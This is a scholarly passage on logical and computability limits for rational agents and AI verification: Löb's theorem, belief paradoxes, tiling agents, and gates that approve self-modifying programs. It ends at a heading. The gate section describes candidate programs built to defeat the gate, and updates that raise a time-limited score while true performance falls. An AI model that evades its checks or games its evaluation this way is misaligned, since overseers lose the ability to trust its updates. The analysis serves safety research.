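Economists met the same obstacle when they tried to define a rational player. Binmore (1987), quoted by Barasz and colleagues, argued in *Modeling Rational Players* that a rational player must be able to exploit opponents who play badly. Such a player can't assume that its opponents reason as it does. Luca Anderlini proved in 1990 that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice, and that this holds even when all the players considered are economic optimisers.

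The game of matching pennies shows why. Each player chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose a program M always halts and makes the best reply to every opponent whose code it reads, so as player 1 it always matches. Player 2 can run M on player 2's own code and choose the opposite side, so M fails to match. Player 2 is then Contrary again, with M as the checker.

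In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always earns more against a fixed move. But when a program chooses the move, the opponent's move can depend on that program's text. For any program X, there is an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Against this opponent, X earns at most 1, while a different program that always defects earns 3. Therefore, no program is best against every opponent. This argument doesn't involve the halting problem.

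Some games have a program that always makes the best reply. Suppose two friends want to meet at either the cinema or the theatre, and the rules send a player to the cinema if their program never halts. A program that runs its opponent and copies the result always makes the best reply. Two of these programs would simulate each other forever, so both players would end up at the cinema. If the rules instead sent the two players to different places when their programs never halted, a program would have to detect when its opponent never halts, which no program can do in general.

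Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, worked out how far restrictions of this kind can help. A program can play rationally if the game belongs to a natural class of solvable games and the opponent also uses a rational algorithm. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player would gain by changing only their own move. Canning also found that rational play is possible on many other combinations of games and opponents, but each combination needs its own algorithm, and no single algorithm is rational on all of them.

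In repeated games, for every program with a fixed amount of memory, there is a best reply that another such program can play, but there may be no way for a program with fixed memory to find it. In *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, Nachbar and Zame found that the problem remains when the players are Turing machines, which have unlimited memory.

### Gates for programs that rewrite themselves

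Some AI systems propose changes to their own code, and an automatic gate, such as a set of tests, accepts or rejects each change. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether a gate can accept exactly the changes that are real improvements. They use a very simple score, which is 1 if a program halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise.

Let the current program p score 0. The proposed replacement q runs the gate on the pair (p, q), outputs 0 if the gate accepts, and outputs 1 if the gate rejects. So q is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it, and the gate is wrong either way. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit program that the gate misjudges.

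In their second theorem, the gate has an easier task. It only has to pick out one improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one, rather than judge every proposal, and it can read the code of the program that generates the list. The generator can still make the gate fail by listing one special candidate, followed by endless copies of p. The candidate runs the gate on the generator's code, outputs 0 if the gate picks it, and outputs 1 otherwise. If the gate picks the candidate, it has picked something no better than p. If it doesn't, the candidate is an improvement that the gate has missed.

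Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins, halts on every sequence of tosses, and gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3. Because it always halts, there are only finitely many sequences to consider. An ordinary program can go through them all, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept if the probability is at least 1/2. This program would be a perfect gate, which the first theorem rules out.

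Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to construct the bad candidate, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer that sees enough of the gate's decisions may learn to predict them. The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a computable procedure.

The guarantees return if the score counts only what a program does within T steps and the gate considers at most B proposals, each generated within a time limit. The gate can then run every candidate and pick one that beats the current program. A candidate can't use the earlier trick, because the gate spends up to T steps simulating each candidate, so any candidate that ran the gate would run out of time and score 0. The limits needn't be fixed numbers, as long as the gate can compute them in advance.

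A gate with a time limit measures only what happens within that limit, and Moser and colleagues show that this can make a program worse with every update. One example has six tasks and four versions of a program. A solution is called slow if it is correct but arrives after the time limit.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Score within the limit | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
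| p0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one task and breaks another. The gate accepts all three updates because the measured score keeps rising, while the true score falls from 6 to 3. None of these programs refers to itself or to the gate. An update could trade slow successes for fast ones by accident, whereas exploiting knowledge of the gate requires a candidate that can predict the gate's decision. This result is therefore probably more useful in practice. The problem also has a simple remedy, which is to repeat the evaluation occasionally with a longer time limit.

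A gate can also require a proof that each change is an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, rewrites its own code only after it proves that the change raises its expected utility. If the proof system is sound, such a gate never accepts a bad change, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many good ones. To prove that program q improves on program p, the gate must prove that p scores 0, which may require a proof that p never halts.

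### Programs written with a proof in mind

Several recent papers draw much broader conclusions. Gumbau Mezquita argues that verifiably safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible in principle, because any system general enough to count as AGI is too expressive for an algorithm to certify. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways (*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*).

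Neither conclusion follows for every property of every system. A program that can run any code it receives raises undecidable questions, such as whether it halts on a given input, but other facts about the same program can be easy to prove. For example, if its last step replaces every output longer than 100 characters with an empty line, then it never outputs more than 100 characters, whatever code it runs.

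Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can judge every AI system, and propose building systems from parts and operations that people have already proved safe. One of their designs needs a judge, a program that can approve or reject any single output. The system runs the judge on each output and replaces any rejected output with a fixed one that the judge is known to approve. Every output is then acceptable, provided that the original program halts, which a step limit can ensure.

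This design also makes rejecting good programs much less of a problem. Suppose a checker approves only programs with the judge built in. It rejects many programs that are already safe, but adding the judge to a safe program changes none of its outputs, so every safe way of behaving is still available, though with a longer running time. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because the checker looks for a piece of text. Adding the judge does cause a problem among agents that read each other's code, because CliqueBot would no longer recognise a copy of itself with a judge added.

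The same method can turn any program into an unexploitable agent. The agent runs the program for at most 1,000 steps and cooperates only if the program chooses C and a search through proofs of at most k symbols finds a proof that the opponent cooperates. It is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot_k, and nobody has to understand the program to know this.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal leaves several problems unsolved. Someone has to write the judge, which means turning human values into a program. A judge that examines one output at a time may miss the effects of a long series of outputs. An agent that calls a safe model in a loop may never halt. Even for a program that always halts, checking every input is possible only if input length is limited, and checking all inputs of L bits takes 2^L runs. Melo and colleagues place their proposal alongside the work of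 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who argue that controllable AGI requires systems built from components with proven safety properties, running on hardware that enforces the requirements.

The microkernel seL4 is a large example of this approach. A microkernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what every other program can access. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues report a machine-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C meet an abstract specification. According to seL4's documentation, the proofs also rule out classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows. These properties could be proved for seL4 even though no algorithm can decide them for every C program.

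The original proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the boot code and 600 lines of assembly code were correct. According to seL4's FAQ, later work removed the need to trust the compiler, but faults may remain in the assembly code, the boot code and the code that manages memory caches. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* adds that the hardware must be free of tampering and run within its operating conditions. Users may also expect things of the kernel that aren't in the specification. None of these gaps comes from Gödel's or Rice's theorems, and the project considers it possible in theory to close the gaps in the low-level code.

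Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that finite machines don't solve the problem. Exhaustive search can check any one finite system, but it may take far too long. And by a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, no algorithm can determine, for every logical statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. The time problem is serious. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) lists several results on the difficulty of verification, including that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. He also notes that these are worst-case results, which don't make every restricted system hard to verify. Trakhtenbrot's theorem has the same limitation as Rice's. It rules out a method that works for all statements, but many individual statements about all finite structures have short proofs. One example is the statement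 that reversing a list never changes its length.

### When the program keeps changing

Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that modify themselves, in which an update rule turns each program into its successor. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the next update will preserve the program's safety status. The proof, which applies Rice's theorem to this property, is correct. Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing.

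A small example shows that this conclusion is false. In the example, a program is safe if it outputs an even number for every input, and the update rule adds 2 to every output, except that an output of 0 becomes 1. This rule makes some safe programs unsafe, and it meets all the conditions of the theorem. But if the first program always outputs 2, the next always outputs 4, the one after that always outputs 6, and so on. The behaviour changes with every update, yet a short proof by induction shows that all of these programs are safe.

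Gumbau Mezquita claims that only another AGI could adequately supervise an AGI, and that this second system would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. But a supervisor that checks proofs can be far simpler than the system it supervises. The system has the harder task of finding a proof that its next action or update is safe, while the supervisor only checks each line. The supervisor will block some safe actions because the system has no proof for them. People must also trust the proof system, and adding another supervisor would not remove that need.

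### What a trusted checker cannot approve

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, examine a checker that may answer "don't know". They call the checker accurate if all its other answers are right, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. They prove that no checker has all three properties.

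The proof concerns whether a program halts on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a "Gödel program", which takes a program P and a record T as input. It checks whether T is a genuine record of A examining P and concluding that P always halts. If not, the Gödel program stops. If so, the Gödel program runs P on the same input, (P, T), and returns a different output from P's.

If A is accurate, the Gödel program always halts, because it runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P halts. But A can never reach that conclusion about the Gödel program. If it did, there would be a record of the conclusion, and the Gödel program, given its own code and that record, would have to return an output different from its own, which is impossible. People who trust A can therefore prove that the Gödel program always halts, even though A can never conclude this.

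Time limits don't remove the problem. For any time limit T, Panigrahy and Sharan describe a program that A must run for almost T steps to judge correctly, although people who trust A have a short proof that the program doesn't halt within T steps. They also loosen the accuracy requirement so that A's stated probabilities need only be within 0.25 of the true ones. Even then, if A always halts, it always abstains on some program that halts with probability at least 0.99.

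The theorem doesn't show that people reason better than machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from older arguments by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that people do. A may be able to prove the statement "if A is accurate, the Gödel program always halts". People can conclude that the program always halts only by assuming that A is accurate, and if that assumption is wrong, they haven't proved their conclusion. A machine could make the same assumption. A second checker that takes A's accuracy as an axiom can approve A's Gödel program, much as PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. But the second checker has its own Gödel program, which it can't approve without assuming its own accuracy.

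## Beliefs about beliefs in a single language

PA stays consistent partly because it doesn't prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. Models of rational agents often include this kind of self-trust by assuming that an agent knows only truths, or that it takes everything it believes to be true. If the agent's language can describe its own beliefs, such assumptions lead to contradictions, which are worse than incompleteness.

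Let Bel(φ) be a formula that means "the agent believes φ", in a language that includes arithmetic. Like □φ, it contains only the number of φ. Logicians call Bel a predicate on sentences. Because sentences have numbers, the language can have variables for sentences, so an agent can express "I have a false belief" as "there is some x such that I believe x and x is not true". Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, argues that common-sense reasoning needs a language that can express such thoughts. But the diagonal lemma applies to Bel as it does to any other formula.

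### An agent that trusts all its beliefs

Suppose an agent meets these conditions for all sentences φ and ψ:

- It believes the axioms of arithmetic and every truth of logic.
- If it believes φ → ψ and also believes φ, it believes ψ (closure).
- If it believes φ, it believes Bel(φ) (positive introspection).
- It believes Bel(φ) → φ (self-trust).

Closure and positive introspection correspond to the derivability conditions for PA. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence B equivalent to ¬Bel(B), which informally reads "I don't believe this sentence".

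| Line | The agent believes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B ↔ ¬Bel(B) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | Bel(B) → B | self-trust |
| 3 | Bel(B) → ¬B | line 1 |
| 4 | ¬Bel(B) | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | B | lines 1 and 4 |
| 6 | Bel(B) | positive introspection, from line 5 |
| 7 | ⊥ | lines 4 and 6 |

A contradiction implies everything, so the agent believes every sentence. This is the impossibility theorem for belief that Richmond Thomason published in 1980.

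Löb's theorem shows that the agent can't avoid the problem just by not trusting itself about strange sentences like B. Suppose the agent trusts itself about only one ordinary sentence, "it will rain tomorrow", and also believes that its beliefs satisfy closure and positive introspection. By Löb's argument, whatever the forecast, the agent then believes that it will rain tomorrow.

An agent can believe everything, and someone else can still describe it without contradiction. Richard Montague's 1963 theorem about knowledge is more damaging because the contradiction is in the description itself. Montague showed that a theory with enough arithmetic is inconsistent if it has a predicate Know that satisfies two principles. The first, truth, is that the theory proves Know(φ) → φ for every φ. The second, necessitation, is that whenever the theory proves φ, it also proves Know(φ). The proof is the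 same seven lines, with "the theory proves" in place of "the agent believes", Know in place of Bel, and necessitation as the reason for line 6.

| | Montague (knowledge) | Thomason (belief) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | part of the theory | the agent believes it |
| Link to truth | the theory proves Know(φ) → φ | the agent believes Bel(φ) → φ |
| Awareness | the agent knows whatever the theory proves | the agent believes that it believes φ whenever it does |
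| Closure | not needed | needed |
| Result | the theory is inconsistent | the agent believes every sentence |

Each principle is plausible. Nobody can know something false, and an ideal reasoner should be able to follow any proof. Self-trust is the easiest to doubt, since most people accept that some of their beliefs are false. But nobody can identify one of their current beliefs as false. Perlis asks readers to imagine someone who believes that 1337 is prime and also that it is not true that 1337 is prime. An agent can regard each of its beliefs as true when considering it, but it can't safely adopt the general principle that whatever it may believe is true.

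### Why S5 and KD45 are consistent

Game theorists usually describe knowledge with a logic called S5 and belief with one called KD45. Kφ means "the agent knows φ" and Bφ means "the agent believes φ". The table below uses B for both logics, so B stands for K in the case of S5.

| Principle | Formula | S5 | KD45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ) | axiom | axiom |
| Truth | Bφ → φ | axiom | absent |
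| Consistency | ¬(Bφ ∧ B¬φ) | follows from truth | axiom |
| Positive introspection | Bφ → BBφ | follows from the other axioms | axiom |
| Negative introspection | ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | axiom | axiom |
| Necessitation | from a proof of φ, infer Bφ | rule | rule |

S5 satisfies both of Montague's principles. KD45 satisfies all of Thomason's conditions on belief, including self-trust, which isn't one of its axioms but follows from them. If the agent believes φ, it also believes the weaker statement Bφ → φ. If it doesn't believe φ, then by negative introspection it believes ¬Bφ, which also implies Bφ → φ.

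Both logics are nevertheless consistent, which we can prove by erasing every K and B. Closure becomes (φ → ψ) → (φ → ψ), negative introspection becomes ¬φ → ¬φ, and the other axioms become equally trivial. Necessitation now only infers φ from φ. Every theorem therefore becomes a truth of ordinary logic, so neither logic can prove a contradiction.

This proof fails if someone adds an axiom of the form p ↔ ¬Kp, since erasing K leaves p ↔ ¬p. S5 has no such axiom and can't derive one. K is an operator, meaning it attaches to a formula, as "not" does, rather than to a formula's name. The language has no names or variables for sentences, so the diagonal lemma doesn't apply to it.

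Perlis shows that S5 is consistent because its language can express so little, not because it uses operator notation. He adds to S5 a way of naming sentences and substituting one expression for another, along with a truth predicate whose axioms are restricted so that they are consistent on their own. The combined system has a sentence equivalent to "the agent doesn't know this sentence", and Montague's contradiction follows. The proof doesn't use negative introspection.

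As a result, S5 can't describe some matches between programs. One example is Contrary, which does the opposite of what the checker V predicts. Let p be "Contrary cooperates with CooperateBot", and let Kp mean that V answers "yes". Then p ↔ ¬Kp is a fact about the two programs, and PA proves it. Adding this fact to S5 as an axiom would make S5 inconsistent, so V can't satisfy all of S5's rules for K. The proof-searching checker V_k, for example, satisfies truth but not necessitation, since it wrongly rejects the Contrary built from it.

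### Ann, Bob and the belief that neither can complete

So far, the contradictions have come from an agent's beliefs about itself. In 2006, Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, found a paradox that needs only two players' beliefs about each other. They use "assumption" for a player's strongest belief, the one that implies all the player's other beliefs. The paradox is this sentence:

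*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

If Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong, then what he assumes is, in her view, correct, so she doesn't believe that it's wrong. If she doesn't believe that it's wrong, then what he assumes is, in her view, incorrect, so she does believe that it's wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so Ann and Bob can't have these beliefs.

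The informal argument relies on the word "wrong", much as the liar paradox relies on "true". Brandenburger and Keisler remove this weakness with a *belief model*. Each player has a set of possible states, and in each state the player considers at least one of the other player's states possible. Suppose Bob has three states, b1, b2 and b3, and Ann considers only b1 and b2 possible. She *believes* any set that contains both of these, so she believes {b1, b2} and {b1, b2, b3}. She *assumes* only {b1, b2}, the set of exactly the states she considers possible.

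"Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong" becomes a property D of Ann's states. A state a of Ann has D if Bob rules out a in every state of his that Ann considers possible in a. Suppose that in state a, Ann believes that Bob assumes D. Then in every state of Bob that she considers possible, the states of Ann that he considers possible are exactly those with D.

- If a has D, take any state b that a considers possible. By the definition of D, b rules out a. But b considers every state with D possible, including a.
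- If a lacks D, then a considers possible some state b that considers a possible. But b considers only states with D possible, so a has D.

Both cases are contradictory, so no belief model contains such a state a.

Game theorists would like a model that includes every belief the players could have. Brandenburger and Keisler call a belief model *complete for a language* if, whenever a statement in the language about one player is true in at least one of that player's states, the other player has a state in which they assume it. This is unrelated to the completeness of a formal system. They prove that no belief model is complete for its own first-order language. This language has "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is", and can also express which states a player considers possible in a given state.

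Every model therefore has a hole, a statement that is true in some state of one player but that the other player never assumes. Brandenburger and Keisler show that at least one of six statements is always a hole. The first is a statement that is always true. The other five are "Bob rules out nothing", "Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing", "Bob believes that Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing", "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong", and "Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong".

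If the language can describe every set of states, counting is enough to prove that a small model has a hole. If each player has three states, there are seven non-empty sets of Bob's states, and Ann can assume at most three of them, one in each of her states. But a language with countably many sentences describes only countably many sets, so an infinite model could have enough states. Complete models exist for such a language if it can describe the players' strategies but not their beliefs. If it can also describe beliefs, the paradox produces a hole however many states there are.

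A hole can matter to game theory, even though it doesn't make the model inconsistent. Some explanations of backward induction, which solves a game starting from its last move, need a complete belief model. According to Brandenburger and Keisler, these explanations in effect restrict the language in which the players form their beliefs.

The paradox depends on assuming, which is stronger than believing. If every statement that is true in some state only has to be believed, a suitable model is easy to build. For each state of Bob, the model includes a state of Ann in which she considers only that state possible, and likewise for Bob with each state of Ann. Any non-empty set of Bob's states contains some state b, and Ann believes the set in the state where she considers only b possible.

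Another option is to remove negation from the language but keep "believes" and "assumes". Brandenburger and Keisler prove that complete models then exist. The players can't express D there, but they can express its opposite, that Ann considers possible a state of Bob in which he considers her state possible.

Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, show that the Brandenburger-Keisler paradox is a two-person version of an argument that F. William Lawvere published in 1969, which also yields Gödel's first theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem. If Ann could have all the beliefs in question, every operation on statements that the language can express would leave some statement's truth value unchanged. Negation is such an operation, but it changes every truth value, so Ann cannot have all of these beliefs. The argument also works for longer chains,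 in which Ann believes that Carol believes that Bob assumes something.

### What each way out gives up

Treating knowledge and belief as operators keeps all the principles of S5 and KD45, but the language then can't express "I have a false belief" or form a sentence about an agent's beliefs about that same sentence. Adding a sentence like Contrary's by hand brings the contradiction back.

Another solution is a hierarchy of languages, which Tarski had used for truth. Bel₀ applies only to sentences that contain no belief predicate, Bel₁ applies to sentences that contain no belief predicate except Bel₀, and so on. The diagonal lemma still gives a sentence B₀ equivalent to ¬Bel₀(B₀). But B₀ contains Bel₀, so Bel₀ doesn't apply to it, and ¬Bel₀(B₀) is true. The agent can believe B₀ at level 1 without contradiction. The levels resemble those of the tower PA+n.

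In a hierarchy, no sentence is about all of an agent's beliefs at once. This makes it hard to describe two agents of equal standing who reason about each other. Suppose Ann believes that everything Bob believes about her beliefs is true, and Bob believes that everything Ann believes about his beliefs is true. Each belief covers the other, so each would have to be at a higher level than the other, which is impossible.

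Levels make more sense if they represent moments in time. Perlis gives the example of an agent that has exactly two beliefs and then comes to believe "I have exactly two beliefs". It now has three, so the new belief is false, although it would have been true a moment earlier.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, keeps a single level of language and weakens the principles governing knowledge and belief. He argues that any realistic agent can think about self-referential sentences, and shows that S5 and KD45 become inconsistent once they include such sentences. Since the proof of Löb's theorem uses positive introspection, his two logics drop it for both knowledge and belief. They also drop negative introspection, because it would restore positive introspection. They keep closure, consistent beliefs, and the principle that knowledge is true and implies belief.

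In place of introspection, one of Ahrenbach's logics has the axiom Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ, which means that an agent that believes φ doesn't believe that it fails to know φ. The other has the weaker axiom Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ. Without introspection, an agent can believe something without believing that it does. It still can't believe "it's raining, but I don't believe that it's raining". Under either axiom, the agent could believe this sentence only if it could know it, but knowing it would mean both believing and not believing that it's raining.

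These logics prevent the usual proof of Löb's theorem, but they don't make self-reference safe. They keep truth and necessitation for knowledge, and Montague derived a contradiction from self-reference and these two principles alone. If p ↔ ¬Kp is a theorem, truth gives ¬Kp, so p is a theorem, and necessitation then gives Kp, which contradicts ¬Kp. Ahrenbach's definition of "Löb-safe" doesn't cover this argument, and the models he uses to check his logics contain no self-referential sentences.

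Giving up introspection does not help with the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox either. In *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Yamada (2026) compares it with Moore's paradox, which concerns the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining." An agent with consistent beliefs can believe Moore's sentence unless the agent also has positive introspection. In the Brandenburger–Keisler case, consistency alone makes Ann's belief impossible.

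Perlis gives up different principles. In one of his theories, Bel means provability in the theory itself, and Know(φ) means that φ is both believed and true, where truth is again expressed by a restricted predicate. The theory is consistent if its base theory is. Like provability in PA, belief obeys necessitation but not self-trust, while knowledge obeys truth but not necessitation.

One disadvantage is that Bel refers to a fixed set of axioms. If the agent learns a new fact and adds it as an axiom, Bel still describes only what the agent could prove before. The restricted truth predicate also has the strange consequence that the theory proves a sentence and also proves that the sentence is not true. Let s be a sentence equivalent to ¬Know(s). By Montague's argument, the theory proves s, and therefore Bel(s). Since it proves that the agent believes s but doesn't know it, it also proves that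 s is not true.

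## Trusting another agent that reasons in the same system

Leaving out self-trust keeps PA consistent, but it makes it harder for an agent to hand its work to another agent or to a rewritten version of itself. Yudkowsky's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* introduces "tiling" agents, which approve building agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern can repeat like tiles on a floor. He and Marcello Herreshoff found in 2013 that the most straightforward design for such an agent fails because of Löb's theorem, a difficulty they called the Löbian obstacle.

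### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose program A controls the gates of a dam. Every hour, it reads the water level and chooses a gate setting. A setting is safe if the water never rises above a red line as a result, according to a computer model of the dam that PA can describe. A uses a setting only if it has a PA proof that the setting is safe.

A's owners now offer it a faster program, B, which follows the same rule and uses the same system. Handing the gates to B is an action, so A needs a proof that doing so is safe, which means proving that every setting B uses will be safe. In the table, b is a setting together with the readings that B responds to, and Safe(b) is the sentence that b is safe.

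| Line | Statement | Can PA prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | if B uses b, then □Safe(b) | yes, from B's code |
| 2 | □Safe(b) → Safe(b) | only if it can prove Safe(b) |
| 3 | if B uses b, then Safe(b) | yes, given line 2 |

Line 2 is a self-trust statement, so Löb's theorem applies to it. If PA proved line 2 for every b, it would also prove that every setting is safe, including closing all the gates during a flood.

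A can easily prove that closing the gates in a flood is unsafe, so B will never find a proof that it's safe. But unless something else in B's code prevents B from using this setting, A can't show that B won't use it without proving ¬□Safe(b), "PA has no proof that closing the gates is safe". PA can't prove this, just as it can't prove that "17 is even" has no proof. So A can't prove that B won't flood the valley, even though A knows B's code, shares its axioms and agrees with its standards.

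A could approve B after proving that each setting B might use is safe, but then A would have done all of B's work. Limiting the length of B's proofs leads to much the same problem. If B searches only proofs of at most k symbols, PA can prove that B's settings are safe by checking all those proofs, as it can for FairBot_k. Shorter arguments exist, but a bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that they can't be much shorter than k symbols unless Safe(b) itself has a short proof. A must therefore be allowed proofs roughly as long as B's before it can approve B.

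Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a milder case. A machine M keeps control of its own actions and builds an assistant, M', that only proves theorems. When M' reports that it has proved φ, M learns □φ but can't infer φ. M has to get the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. The same limit applies to M's own reasoning. M may have a short proof that some algorithm would produce a proof of φ, but it still can't infer φ if the proof of φ is too long for M ever to write down.

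### Successors with weaker axioms

A can approve B if A has stronger axioms. If B still uses PA and A uses PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, then A can prove that all of B's settings are safe, much as PA+1 proves that no program exploits FairBot. If B used an unsafe setting, PA could prove by calculation that the water rises above the line, which would contradict the proof that B acted on.

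This argument needs only B's system to be consistent, because "the water never rises above the line" is a Π1 sentence, so a single counterexample refutes it. For more complicated goals, such as refilling the reservoir every time it empties, A needs stronger axioms, including self-trust statements for B's system.

In the same way, an agent that uses PA+3 can approve one that uses PA+2, which can approve one that uses PA+1, which can approve one that uses PA. The agent that uses PA has no weaker system in the tower for its own successor. An agent that starts with PA+ω, which combines all the PA+n, can choose n later, but its first successor has to use some particular PA+n, so the chain is still finite.

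Running out of levels need not be a practical problem. A could start at PA+n with n = 10^100, and its successors could replace themselves every hour for trillions of years without running out. A calculation about a dam also seems unlikely to need the consistency of PA+57. The bigger problem is that an agent can approve only agents with weaker systems. If A hands the gates to B during maintenance, B can't approve handing them back, because A's system is stronger than B's. Two agents can't approve each other, and no agent can approve an exact copy of itself.

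### Vingean reflection

A usually wants a successor, B, because B will be better at the job. In that case, A can't predict what B will do. Someone who could predict every move of a chess grandmaster would play as well as the grandmaster. But a person can be confident that the grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting a single move, and A needs this general kind of confidence in B.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. They ask how an agent can reason reliably about its own future versions once those versions can improve themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work, announced Fallenstein and Soares's paper on the subject in *New report* (2015).

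Giving a successor B weaker axioms than its predecessor A works badly. B may search for proofs much faster than A, but A can prove some true statements that B can't, however long B searches. If the safety of an unusual setting depended on such a statement, the supposedly more capable B couldn't use a setting that A could have used. A also can't approve a successor with better axioms, even if those axioms are the whole reason for replacing A.

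### Chains that never reach the bottom

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to avoid the finite chain. Weaver describes two of their constructions, in which each agent in an infinite sequence can justify activating the next, and no agent's system falls below a fixed strength.

A trick with set theory lets systems grow weaker forever without falling below PA. Let ψ(n) be the statement that no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Let T_n be PA with one extra axiom, "if ψ(n), then T_(n+1) is consistent". Each system's axiom refers to the next system, and the diagonal lemma lets us define all of them at once.

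If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove ψ(n) for each particular n by checking the numbers up to n. So T_0 proves that T_1 is consistent, T_1 proves that T_2 is consistent, and so on without end. An agent that uses T_0 can approve one that uses T_1 for looking after the dam, and each later agent can do the same for its successor.

We still have to rule out that some T_n is inconsistent. Suppose ZFC had a contradiction, and let m be the smallest number that encodes a proof of one. Then ψ(m) would be false, so the extra axiom of T_m would add nothing to PA. T_(m−1) would amount to PA plus the true statement that T_m is consistent, and so on down to T_0, so all the systems would be sound. ZFC can carry out this argument, so it proves that if any T_n is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. Now suppose some T_n were inconsistent. ZFC could verify the contradiction and so prove its own consistency. By the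 second incompleteness theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, every T_n is consistent too.

The construction shows that the chain can be endless, but it's a strange basis for trust, because whether A may hand over a dam depends on an unrelated search for contradictions in set theory. Each successor is still weaker than the agent before it, so B can't hand the gates back to A. No agent in the chain can prove that every agent's system is consistent, because that would include its own.

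### A parameter in place of a level

Parametric polymorphism, which goes back to Fallenstein, lets every agent use the same system. The same proof works for many levels of trust, just as the code of a polymorphic function in programming works for many types of input.

Add a constant κ to PA without specifying which number it stands for. Then, for every formula φ(κ), add this axiom:

If κ > 0 and this system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

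Each agent now acts only if it proves that the water will stay below the line for the next κ hours. Suppose A hands the gates to B, and B acts an hour later under the same rule. B will have proved that the water stays below the line for κ hours from then on. A can infer only that it stays below the line for κ − 1 of those hours, but A checks the first hour itself, which brings the total to κ. If κ is 0, there's nothing to prove. A can therefore approve B, which can approve an exact copy of itself, and so on.

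The new axioms are true for every value of κ. If κ is 0, they are trivially true because the condition κ > 0 fails. If everything the system proves is true when κ is n, then the axioms are true when κ is n + 1. By induction, everything the system proves is true for every value of κ. An agent's proof about κ hours therefore covers any number of hours, so the water never rises above the line.

The system can't prove that κ > 0. If it did, it could use the axioms to prove every self-trust statement that doesn't mention κ, and by Löb's theorem it would prove everything. So if B reports an ordinary theorem φ, A can conclude only "if κ > 0, then φ".

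This makes the method suitable for preventing bad events but not for ensuring that something eventually happens. Suppose the goal is to open an emergency valve at some point, and each agent fully trusts the next agent's proofs about this goal. A knows that B will act only on a proof that someone opens the valve, so A can leave the job to B. B can leave it to C for the same reason, and so on, and nobody ever opens the valve. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox. Every agent in the chain has proved something false, so the agents in an endless chain can't all trust their successors this fully if their systems are sound. Parametric polymorphism avoids the paradox because "someone opens the valve within κ hours" is false when κ is 0, so no agent can prove it just by deferring to the next.

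In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar used HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, to implement a form of trust. Given a proof that φ is provable in the logic, their tool produces a proof of φ. The tool assumes that a large cardinal exists, which is an infinity so large that ZFC can't prove there is one. HOL4 can then build a model in which everything provable without the assumption is true, and show that φ means the same inside the model as outside. The stronger system can therefore rely on proofs in the weaker one, much as PA+1 can rely on proofs in PA. Fallenstein and Kumar also extended the method to a version of parametric polymorphism, intended for software that replaces itself, by assuming an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals.

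### Weaver's assertibility

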